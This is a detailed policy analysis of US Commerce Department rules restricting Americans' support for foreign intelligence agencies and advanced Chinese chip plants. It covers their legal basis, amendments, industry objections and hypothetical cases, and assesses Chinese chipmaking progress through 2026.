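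Congress widened the authority in December 2022. An amendment in the annual defence bill replaced the reference to military intelligence services with "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". This gave BIS power over work for civilian intelligence agencies, police-type agencies and ordinary armed forces. BIS still had to write a rule before the new wording restricted anyone's work.

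That took 19 months to reach even the proposal stage. A BIS official said in March 2024 that the agency was still working on it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). In July BIS proposed to require licences for US-person support to:

- civilian and military intelligence agencies in 45 countries;
- the armed forces and other military end users of Macau and the D:5 countries;
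- military production, a new category for work on making military goods.

Applications for intelligence work involving China would generally have faced a presumption of denial. A companion proposal dealt with foreign security agencies.

BIS extended the comment period to mid-October. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who had helped to write the 2022 amendment, welcomed the proposal but found a weakness in its treatment of private contractors. As MeriTalk's *Sen. Wyden Wants Commerce to Tighten Tech Export Control Rules* reported, he pointed out that an American supplier would need no licence to deal with a foreign spyware company that kept its client list secret, as most do. The supplier would not "know" that an intelligence agency was the customer. He wanted BIS to require a licence unless the spyware company swore that it had no intelligence agency clients outside a list of trusted countries.

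BIS did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The second Trump administration kept the project on its agenda and projected an interim final rule for July 2026, but had not issued one by the end of that month.

On 25 August 2026 Wyden and five other members of Congress, three of them Republicans, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). They complained that the intelligence agencies of many foreign countries could still legally hire consultants in the United States and buy advanced American surveillance, cyber and AI technology, and they blamed administrations of both parties for the delay. Reuters noted that the letter came a month before a planned visit to Washington by Chinese President Xi Jinping, while members of both parties were pressing for a harder line on China.

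The lawmakers somewhat overstated how much was legal when they wrote that American companies could still provide support services to "military, security, and intelligence end-users in China". The 2021 rule covers military intelligence, and ITAR covers help with weapons. But they were right on their central point, that BIS had held the power to regulate work for the Ministry of State Security for more than three years and had not used it.

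They also wanted BIS to require a licence everywhere except in listed trusted countries, rather than only in the 45 countries it had proposed. To qualify as trusted, a government would need a strong human-rights record and could not spy on the United States. This would make it harder for a government like the Emirates' to escape the rule because officials had left it off a list. It would also force BIS to reveal publicly which friendly governments it did not trust, which may help explain why officials prefer to list adversaries.

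BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. It issued a major rule in November, but that rule concerns Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS placed the new restriction in section 744.24, the number the 2024 proposal had reserved for intelligence agencies.

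## The October 2022 rule on support for advanced Chinese chip plants

BIS acted much faster against advanced Chinese chip plants than it has against civilian spy agencies. It released its chip rule on Friday 7 October 2022 without first publishing a proposal or asking for comments, and the restrictions on US persons took effect the following Wednesday.

Most of the rule concerned goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China powerful AI chips, certain chipmaking equipment, and anything subject to the EAR that the sender knew an advanced plant would use to make chips. These requirements did not cover foreign equipment with too little American content or technology to fall under the EAR, so a Chinese plant could still buy such a machine and pay an American to install it. BIS therefore added paragraph (c)(2)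 to section 744.6 as an is-informed notice addressed to all US persons.

In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the official in charge, gave a broad reason for the rule, saying that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in advanced chips but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". She talked mostly about AI, which she said could speed up military planning and help with electronic warfare and surveillance. But the controls depend on the technical features of chips and do not define AI.

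### Which plants and which activities

A plant counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, with non-planar transistors or from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later;
- NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, with at least 128 layers of cells;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less.

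Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon, usually as thin fins, whereas older transistors lie flat on it. A chip that meets one of these tests is roughly what BIS now calls an "advanced-node integrated circuit".

The notice covered shipping or transferring an item not subject to the EAR, facilitating its shipment or transfer, and servicing it. The notice's scope depended on what the US person knew about the plant.

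| What the US person knows | Items covered |
|---|---|
| The plant makes advanced chips | Anything outside the EAR |
| The plant makes chips, but they may not be advanced | Equipment, materials, software and technology that match the electronics entries on the Commerce Control List |
| Nothing about the end use | A short list of specialised chipmaking equipment, with its software and technology |

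The middle row is strict because someone who cannot find out what a plant makes still needs a licence for the listed kinds of item. BIS would start from a presumption of denial, but it would review applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or listed allied and partner countries. It expected the main part of the notice to produce five licence applications a year.

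### How BIS connected chips to weapons

Congress had authorised controls on Americans' work for particular kinds of weapons programme and for military intelligence. It had not mentioned chip plants, so BIS had to link them to weapons.

BIS reasoned that advanced chips calculate faster and store more data, which helps weapons designers model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China follows a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argued that this made it difficult for an American to tell which products would end up in a weapons programme. The older restrictions generally applied only to people who knew their work would support weapons, so they were becoming less effective. BIS concluded that work connected with any advanced plant "could involve" support for weapons, even if the person doing it could not determine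 the end use.

As evidence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed to Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a list of foreign bodies subject to extra licence requirements. Four of them were linked to supercomputers that officials believed China used in nuclear explosive activities. BIS also cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

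### The withdrawals of October 2022

Companies began withdrawing staff before they had worked out what the rule required. On 12 October ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, told its US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China while it determined which plants the rule affected. The same day The Wall Street Journal reported that two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of flash memory, and stopped installing and supporting equipment there.

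The American toolmakers would have had to stop much of this work even without a US-person rule. Their machines, spare parts and unpublished technical knowledge are largely subject to the EAR, so the new controls on items applied no matter who did the repair. An engineer's status as a US person mattered more at the Chinese plants and at ASML, much of whose equipment was outside the EAR.

According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, which cited media reports, US persons in the affected Chinese plants were asked to leave within days. It added that several companies from the United States and allied countries had obtained permission to keep American employees working in China.

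BIS's wording probably contributed to some of the departures. Its summary of the rule described restrictions on "support" for making advanced chips, and Kendler used the same word at a briefing on 13 October. Elsewhere in section 744.6, support includes any employment that may help a listed programme. Someone who relied on the summary could easily have concluded that Americans could not hold any job at an advanced Chinese plant. Kendler also told multinational companies that their Chinese plants' need for a licence depended partly on whether a US person was involved, which gave the companies a reason to move Americans off the work.

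The operative text was narrower, as the Bureau of Industry and Security made clearer on 28 October in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). Under this guidance, the restrictions applied to people who authorised a shipment, delivered it or serviced the equipment. They did not extend to clerical work, to carrying out someone else's decision to approve a shipment, or to chip development and production work not directly related to providing or servicing specific items. All this assumed there was no evidence that the person knew of a violation.

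The guidance also treated each building as a separate plant. If one building on a campus made 14-nanometre chips and another made 28-nanometre chips, the restriction applied only to the first. If both production lines were in the same building, it applied to both.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this helped. The JD Supra note criticised BIS for not publishing the explanation with the rule, and said it was unclear whether all the departures had been necessary. Another firm wrote in JD Supra (2022) that BIS evidently did not mean to target Americans in the Chinese chip industry broadly, but that those working for Chinese companies might not be reassured. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) warned that almost any direct support for servicing was still prohibited. Even after the guidance came out, Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*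 summarised the rule as a ban on US persons supporting any advanced Chinese plant.

From 12 October, an American who repaired Japanese machines at an advanced plant needed a licence to continue, but one who developed manufacturing processes there or ran the payroll probably did not. There seems to be no public count that separates the two groups. Some people may also have left because their employers did not want to risk a mistake, or because they themselves were unwilling to depend on guidance that BIS could change.

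### How the text has changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the notice to Macau in January 2023. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the notice more thoroughly that October, extending it to the remaining D:5 countries and formally defining "advanced-node integrated circuits". Most importantly, it exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in country groups A:5 and A:6, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country is the majority owner. The two groups include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

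This exemption would have covered most of the ASML employees who stopped work in 2022. BIS said it did not want to make it unduly hard for US persons to work for American and allied companies. The restriction had also achieved little in such cases, because a Dutch company could send a Dutch engineer instead of an American one.

Three more sets of amendments followed. The first came in a corrections rule released in March 2024, which Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor* says updated and clarified the 2023 changes. The second was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, which brought more foreign-made chip equipment under the EAR. This makes the US-person notice less important, since the notice covers only items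 outside the EAR, but the ordinary licensing rules apply to the equipment instead.

The last amendment came in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The resulting text, as the eCFR showed it in August 2026, keeps the three levels of knowledge in the table but differs from the 2022 version in several ways:

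- The first two levels apply only to plants whose owner, or ultimate parent company, is based in Macau or a D:5 country. The original covered every advanced plant in China, including those of South Korean companies.
- Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.
- Servicing the specialised equipment in the bottom row needs a licence only at a plant that makes advanced chips.
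- The exclusion for clerical work, which BIS first announced in its 2022 guidance, is now part of the regulation.

Applications involving Chinese companies still generally face a presumption of denial, but BIS reviews them case by case if something that does not need a licence under the notice could perform the same function. BIS also considers the level of technology, the customers, the applicant's compliance plans and whether refusal would break an existing contract. No licence exception is available.

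BIS's November 2026 rule does not appear to have changed any of this. The National Law Review describes amendments to sections 742.6, 743.10, 744.23 and 744.24 but mentions none to section 744.6, and neither does Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### When advice alone needs a licence

The chip notice is much narrower than the weapons restrictions in the same section. Those restrictions bar an American from any job that she knows may help a Chinese missile programme, but at a chip plant she needs a licence only to deliver or service an item, or to authorise its delivery.

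Advice can still be covered, because the EAR define "items" to include technology. Suppose an American consultant has a Japanese toolmaker's unpublished instructions for running an etcher, and the instructions are not subject to the EAR. If he emails them to a Chinese plant that he knows makes advanced chips, he transmits an item and needs a licence, even if the instructions are not on the Commerce Control List. He should also need a licence to read them out over the telephone, since technology may take the form of speech.

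If he learned the method at an American toolmaker, his advice is likely US technology, so he would probably need a licence under section 744.23, which restricts items subject to the EAR. The chip notice covers know-how that the rest of the EAR does not, such as what an American learned while working in Japan.

Advice may also amount to servicing. An engineer in Singapore who guides a Chinese technician through a repair by video call is arguably servicing the machine, even though she hasn't touched it. If Arnold & Porter were right that almost any direct support for servicing is prohibited, she would need a licence unless her employer's nationality exempted her.

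The rule probably does not cover other advice, such as telling the plant's managers that their engineers change too many settings at once or that they should hire more people to study defects. The consultant gives them no specific item, and his advice is not directly related to servicing one. But an inexperienced plant may lack exactly this kind of judgement.

A number that the consultant works out himself is a harder case. If he studies the plant's data and recommends a lower gas pressure, his recommendation is information for producing chips, so it seems to be technology, but giving it to the plant may not be a transfer. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and a setting that an employee works out inside the plant has had the same end use and end user from the start. The argument is weaker for an outside consultant, who may already know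 the answer when he arrives.

### Four Americans

Suppose an American process engineer works for a Chinese company at a plant that makes 7-nanometre processors. The exemption for allied companies does not cover her, because her employer is Chinese. She can still study defects, design experiments and change the production process without a licence under paragraph (c)(2). But she needs one to install or repair a Japanese etcher, or to approve its delivery.

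In practice these tasks are hard to separate. If an etching machine starts damaging wafers, she might change a setting, clean the chamber and replace a worn part in the same afternoon. Changing the setting looks like process work, while the cleaning and replacement look like servicing. A cautious employer would have someone else do the servicing while she went on teaching her colleagues to recognise the problem. But if she learned that the plant was making chips for a missile programme, the broader weapons restriction would apply to her whole job.

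Another American repairs lithography machines at the same plant for a company based in the Netherlands. The notice doesn't apply to him, although he does the work it describes. In October 2022 he would have needed a licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because the plant is Chinese-owned. Dutch export controls may still restrict his employer.

The exemption covers individuals, not companies. If the Dutch firm's American subsidiary arranged the repair, the subsidiary could need a licence because it is itself a US person, even though its engineer would not need one. An American freelancer may also use the exemption when working for the Dutch firm, but not when doing the same work for a Chinese firm.

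An American director of a Chinese equipment dealer needs a licence to authorise moving a Japanese etcher from the dealer's warehouse to an advanced chip plant, even if he never sees the machine and knows little about etching. An American clerk who then books the lorry does not need a licence.

The dealer could ask the director to leave the decision to his Chinese colleagues. Arnold & Porter read the 2022 guidance as allowing US persons to give clerical help once a non-US person had approved the project. This keeps Americans out of the decision, but the plant still gets the etcher. It would offer little protection if the director kept negotiating the deal in private, because the rule still covers "facilitating" a transfer.

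Suppose an American professor visits the plant and explains published papers on plasma etching. She does not need a licence under the notice, because paragraph (d) excludes published information and the results of fundamental research. The plant's engineers may learn a great deal from her explanation, but the information is already available to anyone.

Her legal position might change when she takes questions. She would be passing on technology if she revealed a supplier's unpublished settings, but probably not if she drew on general experience to suggest a likely cause for a fault an engineer described. The line is clear enough for a prepared lecture, but much less clear for a paid visit of several months in which she helps solve problems as they arise.

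### The industry's objections

In comments sent to BIS in January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) supported narrow controls for national security but objected to how BIS had designed the October 2022 rule. Its members had a great deal to lose, because they account for more than 99% of the American semiconductor industry by revenue and China provided 36% of that revenue in 2021.

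It argued that only a small group of specialists could understand the new rules, so some companies would break them by mistake and others would avoid American products and services that were legal. The withdrawals of October 2022 are consistent with the second concern.

The association's other main objection was that the United States had acted alone. It expected foreign companies to supply the same equipment and services, earn the income American firms had lost and spend it on research. It pointed out that Dutch and Japanese law already let those governments restrict their nationals' help with weapons programmes, and asked BIS to persuade them to use those powers on advanced chips. If they refused, the association wanted BIS to temporarily license US persons to provide civilian services that China could readily get elsewhere. It also asked BIS to publish major rules as proposals before making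 them final.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 43 relevant comments by October 2023, when it replied. To complaints that the rule was too broad, it answered by claiming to have used "a scalpel approach". It agreed that controls work better when allies share them, but considered the danger too urgent to wait for them. As concessions, officials would give more weight to whether China could replace a restricted item, and most of the 2023 changes would take effect after a 30-day delay. But BIS again issued the changes without proposing them first.

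One commenter observed that no ally had told its citizens that helping to make advanced chips in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS replied by pointing to its changes for Americans who work for American and allied companies. Those changes addressed the unfairness to those employees, but BIS did not defend the connection between chips and weapons or name an ally that accepted it.

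Another commenter wanted stricter controls because Chinese chipmakers might resell their equipment to military suppliers. BIS replied that existing licence requirements covered such resales, and noted that equipment exporters usually have staff on site to help run the machines. Those service engineers may also notice when a machine is removed, so withdrawing them could make resales harder to detect, a drawback BIS did not discuss.

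### Whether the weapons theory would survive in court

No company or worker appears to have challenged the notice in court. A challenger would probably begin with the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises controls on US persons' activities "relating to specific" nuclear explosive devices, missiles and other listed subjects. An American who repairs an etcher at a plant that makes phone processors has no obvious connection to a specific missile. BIS made this problem worse by explaining that it requires a licence even when the American cannot determine what the chips are for.

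The items are also only distantly connected to any weapon. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes the rule as covering essentially commercial items several stages earlier in the supply chain than export controls usually cover. If such a distant connection is enough to justify controls, BIS could use the same argument for work on electricity supply, industrial software or engineering education. A court might doubt that Congress would have listed particular weapons if it meant to allow control of almost any advanced industry.

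BIS's evidence also has a gap. One of the organisations it cited, China's National University of Defense Technology, had built its supercomputers with American processors. This shows that advanced chips can help nuclear research, but not that China's own plants were supplying chips for it. A challenger could also quote Kendler's aim of the largest possible lead, which sounds more like a policy on technological competition than on weapons.

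The government would answer that "relating to" is broad and that the Act also lets BIS control activities that "may support" the listed programmes. Weapons laboratories do need powerful computers, and controls on American chips give China a reason to make its own. BIS could add that China hides the connection between civilian plants and military users, so a rule that required proof of that connection in each case would rarely stop anything. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such predictions about national security.

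Limits on judicial review would also help BIS. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, but it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions do not apply here. A challenger could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court held that such a claim succeeds only when an agency acts entirely beyond its authority and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The 2018 Act does not specifically prohibit treating chip plants as support for weapons.

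The challenger seems to have the better argument on the wording alone, but the standard of review favours the government and would probably decide a civil case. The government's position would be weaker in a criminal prosecution, because the court would have to decide what the law prohibited before it could convict, and judges traditionally resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

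The 2023 exemption has made a lawsuit less likely because it covers many of the people with the strongest reason to sue. Most of the individuals still affected work for Chinese companies and may not want to attract the government's attention. American toolmakers could sue, but they depend on BIS for their other licences.

BIS could also base the rule on the December 2022 amendment, which covers work for foreign military services. A restriction on work at plants that supply the Chinese armed forces would fit that wording better than it would fit a theory about nuclear weapons and missiles. But BIS would then need evidence about which plants those were, and it originally argued that outsiders often cannot tell.

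## What happened to Chinese chipmaking after the Americans left, 2022 to 2026

In the four years after BIS restricted Americans' work at advanced Chinese chip plants, China's leading chipmakers kept improving their products but stayed well behind the best foreign plants. Judging what the restriction contributed requires knowing how many people it affected, how they responded, and what else changed at the same plants.

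### The Americans in Chinese chipmaking

Nobody seems to have published a full count. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, according to Geek News Central (2022). Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives.

The lower figure leaves out green-card holders, ordinary engineers and everyone at unlisted companies, which in 2022 included the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. But such counts also include people whose work the notice barely affected. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* includes AmLogic, which designs chips and pays other firms to make them, so its executives had little to do with deliveries or repairs at advanced plants.

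Many of these Americans were born in China, studied and worked in the United States, became citizens there and then went back. A semiconductor investor quoted in Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions* called the choice between their citizenship and their jobs "inhuman".

YMTC asked its US employees in core technical posts to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), which relayed a Financial Times report. Reuters could not say how many such employees there were. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, reportedly a US passport holder, had become deputy chair before the rule came out, according to Asia Financial. Semiconductor Digest also reported resignations at CXMT and two other companies. Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, told its American staff to stop research work, according to Gordon, though BIS's guidance later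 that month suggests that the rule did not require this.

TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* concluded that the rule would affect fewer people than the industry had first feared. Reporters rarely followed individuals after they resigned, so there is no public count of how many joined exempt American or allied companies, gave up their citizenship or left the industry.

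### Changing jobs and passports at AMEC

The best-documented case is AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes plasma etchers. Its founder, Gerald Yin, was born in Beijing in 1944, earned a doctorate in California and spent two decades at American companies, including the toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials. According to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026), he founded AMEC in 2004 with 15 engineers from Silicon Valley. The Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* reported that in October 2022, six of AMEC's executives and leading researchers were US citizens.

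AMEC makes tools rather than chips, so under the chip notice its American researchers could probably have kept designing etchers without a licence. Yin, its chairman, was in a more awkward position because the notice also covers approving deliveries to advanced plants, and he could hardly have stayed out of decisions about AMEC's most important customers.

Some months after the rule, two US citizens left AMEC's board. One of them, Du Zhiyou, stayed as deputy general manager and a core technical employee (Zhang, *US directors resign from board of Shanghai-listed chip equipment firm*). Two more, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later gave up their status as "core technical personnel" but remained employees, in new positions that AMEC did not disclose (Shen, *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*). All four cited personal reasons. Du, Ni and Yang may have stopped doing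 work that worried the company's lawyers, but colleagues could still ask them for advice.

Yin changed his nationality instead. AMEC's annual report for 2022 described him as a US citizen, the next one omitted his nationality, and the report for 2024 gave it as Chinese (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*). In a January 2026 filing, the company said that he would sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change. AMEC did not explain why he made it, and Yin, who is in his eighties and lives in Shanghai, might have had reasons other than the US restrictions. Legally, he is no longer a US person as long as he stays outside the United States, though he still has the knowledge he gained in California.

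He still needs a licence to pass on unpublished American technology, but not to work with Chinese or Japanese equipment. The United States also lost practical leverage over him, because American prosecutors, taxes and passport rules affect a US citizen abroad more than they affect a Chinese citizen.

AMEC grew quickly throughout this period. Its revenue rose by about 45% in 2024, and its research spending nearly doubled, to 2.45 billion yuan (about $340 million). The company said it could develop a new tool in under two years, down from three to five. In August 2026 Yin said he wanted AMEC to cover more than 60% of the categories of high-end chipmaking equipment within five years (China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026)).

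### What the chipmakers achieved

BIS had set its thresholds close to the most advanced chips that Chinese companies were then making in volume. The table compares Sixth Tone's account of three companies in October 2022 with what later became known.

| Company | October 2022 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Mass-producing flash memory with 128 layers; planning trial production of 232 | 232-layer memory on sale by November 2022 |
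| CXMT | Making 19-nanometre DRAM; developing 17 | Fifth-generation DRAM in mass production in September 2026 |
| SMIC | Mass-producing 14-nanometre logic chips; developing 10 and 7 | 7-nanometre phone processors in 2023; a denser process of the same class by 2026 |

The departures should have mattered most at YMTC. The market-research firm TrendForce (2022) wrote that Americans had played a key role in the company's technical advances and expected its development to suffer. Industry participants told Caixin that the 232-layer plan would now be difficult. The analysis firm TechInsights then found 232-layer YMTC memory in a drive on sale that November. YMTC must have developed that product, and probably made those chips, while its Americans were still there, so the finding does not show that the company could do without them. The newer generation that TechInsights identified in early 2025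 is better evidence that it could, because by then YMTC had worked without most of them for two years.

In December 2022 the United States also put YMTC on the Entity List, and the company then reportedly cut up to 10% of its workforce, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff*. Within about ten weeks, YMTC had lost its American employees, its American service engineers and much of its supply of American equipment.

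SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made a simple 7-nanometre-class chip for cryptocurrency mining before the rule. TechInsights identified the chip in July 2022. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more complex 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, the Kirin 9000S (listed in a timeline by the research institute MERICS). A later teardown of the Kirin 9030 showed that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packed transistors more densely. But it was still a 7-nanometre-class process, and its chips were much less power-efficient than foreign ones (Lee (2026), *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

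Huawei has since put the Kirin 9050 into mass production. The company says the new series has 53.5% more transistors in a given area and credits much of the improvement to a technique called LogicFolding, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. LogicFolding changes how designers arrange circuits, so the figure does not show that SMIC can print finer features than before.

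SMIC's more immediate problem in 2026 was volume. Fifteen Chinese designers of AI chips were competing for its limited 7-nanometre-class capacity, according to Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Still, a chipmaker can profit from an inefficient process when its customers have few alternatives. SMIC's third-quarter net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

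CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026, along with two new memory chips for mobile devices, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the same state newspaper. The announcement did not include yields.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, would be the best single measure of how much the departures hurt Chinese chipmaking, because raising it depends heavily on experienced engineers, but chipmakers keep it secret. Outsiders can take apart a Kirin processor and measure its transistors, but they cannot tell how many defective ones SMIC discarded.

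Chinese toolmakers gained customers too. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) puts their share of the home market at about 14% in 2023. Tom's Hardware put it at roughly 35% in 2025, though the two estimates may not count the same equipment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects Naura and AMEC to be among the companies that emerge as national champions. Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, cleaning and deposition (adding thin layers of material), and worst in lithography.

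### The lithography prototype

A lithography machine projects a chip's circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Most plants use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, for the finest patterns. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. SMIC instead uses DUV machines and exposes the same layer several times, which costs more and produces more faulty chips.

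Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's products. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

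The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, though some of the surrounding facts are easier to check. Policy documents show that China began aggressively recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, now leads a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

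Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they had the knowledge and few remaining obligations to an employer. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The people who spoke to Reuters said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

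The project also tries to recover know-how from the machines themselves. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a part successfully earn a bonus. An ASML technician could teach them the same things much faster, but the footage gives other people a record to study.

Even the veterans could not supply everything the prototype needed. It lags behind ASML's products largely because the Chinese team could not get comparable mirrors. ASML buys its optics from the German company Carl Zeiss, which takes months to make the mirrors for an EUV machine, and an engineer who knows how to fit a mirror does not necessarily know how to polish one. The know-how for one machine is spread over several companies and countries, so China would have to recruit from all of them or work out the rest itself.

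American rules about people had little effect on this project. A Chinese citizen who spent his career at ASML in the Netherlands and retired to Shenzhen was never a US person. Some of what he knows may count as American technology and so fall under the EAR, since ASML developed its light source with the American company Cymer, which it bought in 2013. But to enforce the EAR against him, officials would first have to identify him, and he works under a false name in a closed compound.

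The chip notice might not even have stopped an American from joining the Shenzhen laboratory, because the laboratory had not made any chips. Two other people told Reuters that China had given passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep their existing nationality, although it officially forbids dual nationality. A Chinese passport alone would not have freed any Americans among them from the rule.

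China was already seeking foreign experts before the October 2022 restrictions, though the restrictions may have given it reason to intensify the search. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020.

By October 2026 no one had yet reported a working chip from the prototype. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. According to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, commercial machines need roughly 500 watts.

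The start-up's figure for its EUV light source, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, looks comparable to what Western suppliers achieved around 2012, but the start-up seems to have measured the light at the source, before collection losses. It showed the device at a fair without switching it on, so its figures are only claims. Its founders came from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University rather than from ASML, which suggests that China is not relying on poached engineers alone. American Affairs counted about 30 organisations around Huawei working on advanced lithography.

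Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, doubts that China can build a system for volume production within a decade. He pointed out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography industry, never built one. He added that controlling particles and hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of know-how. ASML needed nearly two decades to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial production. China should be faster, since it can copy ASML's solution and has some of the people who worked on it, but its own prototype's first light is a poor guide to how much faster.

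China has made more progress with DUV. According to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned company called Aishengna began producing immersion DUV machines in July 2026. These print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Aishengna planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese machines still need testing and perform much worse than ASML's, but they would give SMIC a fallback if the Dutch stopped servicing its existing machines.

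### Separating the loss of people from the loss of tools

The same rule contained the chip notice and the equipment ban. That day BIS also put YMTC on its Unverified List, which imposes extra conditions on American suppliers. BNN Bloomberg reported that it was unclear at the time whether American toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC's plant because of that list or the other restrictions. Even good engineers can do little without spare parts, so if YMTC's yields fell that winter, the cause could have been a lack of engineers, parts or both.

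Trade statistics can't settle the matter. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products to China and other destinations between January 2017 and August 2024. American exports of the affected chips to China fell by 21%. American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no statistically significant change, while those from other supplier countries rose by about 66% on average. The study treats the October 2022 measures, including the licence requirement for US persons, as a single event. Its product categories also don't separate machines for advanced plants from those for older ones.

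The results do show that the equipment ban had large gaps, as do China's record imports of chipmaking equipment in 2025 (Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*, 2026). Much of this equipment probably went to plants making older chips, which the ban largely did not cover, but a congressional investigation found that companies under various American restrictions were among the leading toolmakers' best customers between 2022 and 2024 (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*).

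No Chinese plant seems to have lost only its American staff or only its American tools, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. SMIC comes closest to having lost only the people, because the United States had already cut it off in 2020 from the American equipment it needed for its most advanced chips. The October 2022 change therefore affected its servicing and its older American tools more than its access to the newest ones. If American engineers had been essential, SMIC's advanced production should have faltered soon afterwards, but within a year it was supplying Huawei with 7-nanometre processors. This is evidence against a large effect from losing the engineers, although SMIC may have had stocks of parts, and nobody outside the company knows how many wafers it wasted.

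SMIC also kept its other foreign engineers. McGuire, a former American official who helped develop export-control policy, told Congress in November 2025 that US companies had stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese plants, but that allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

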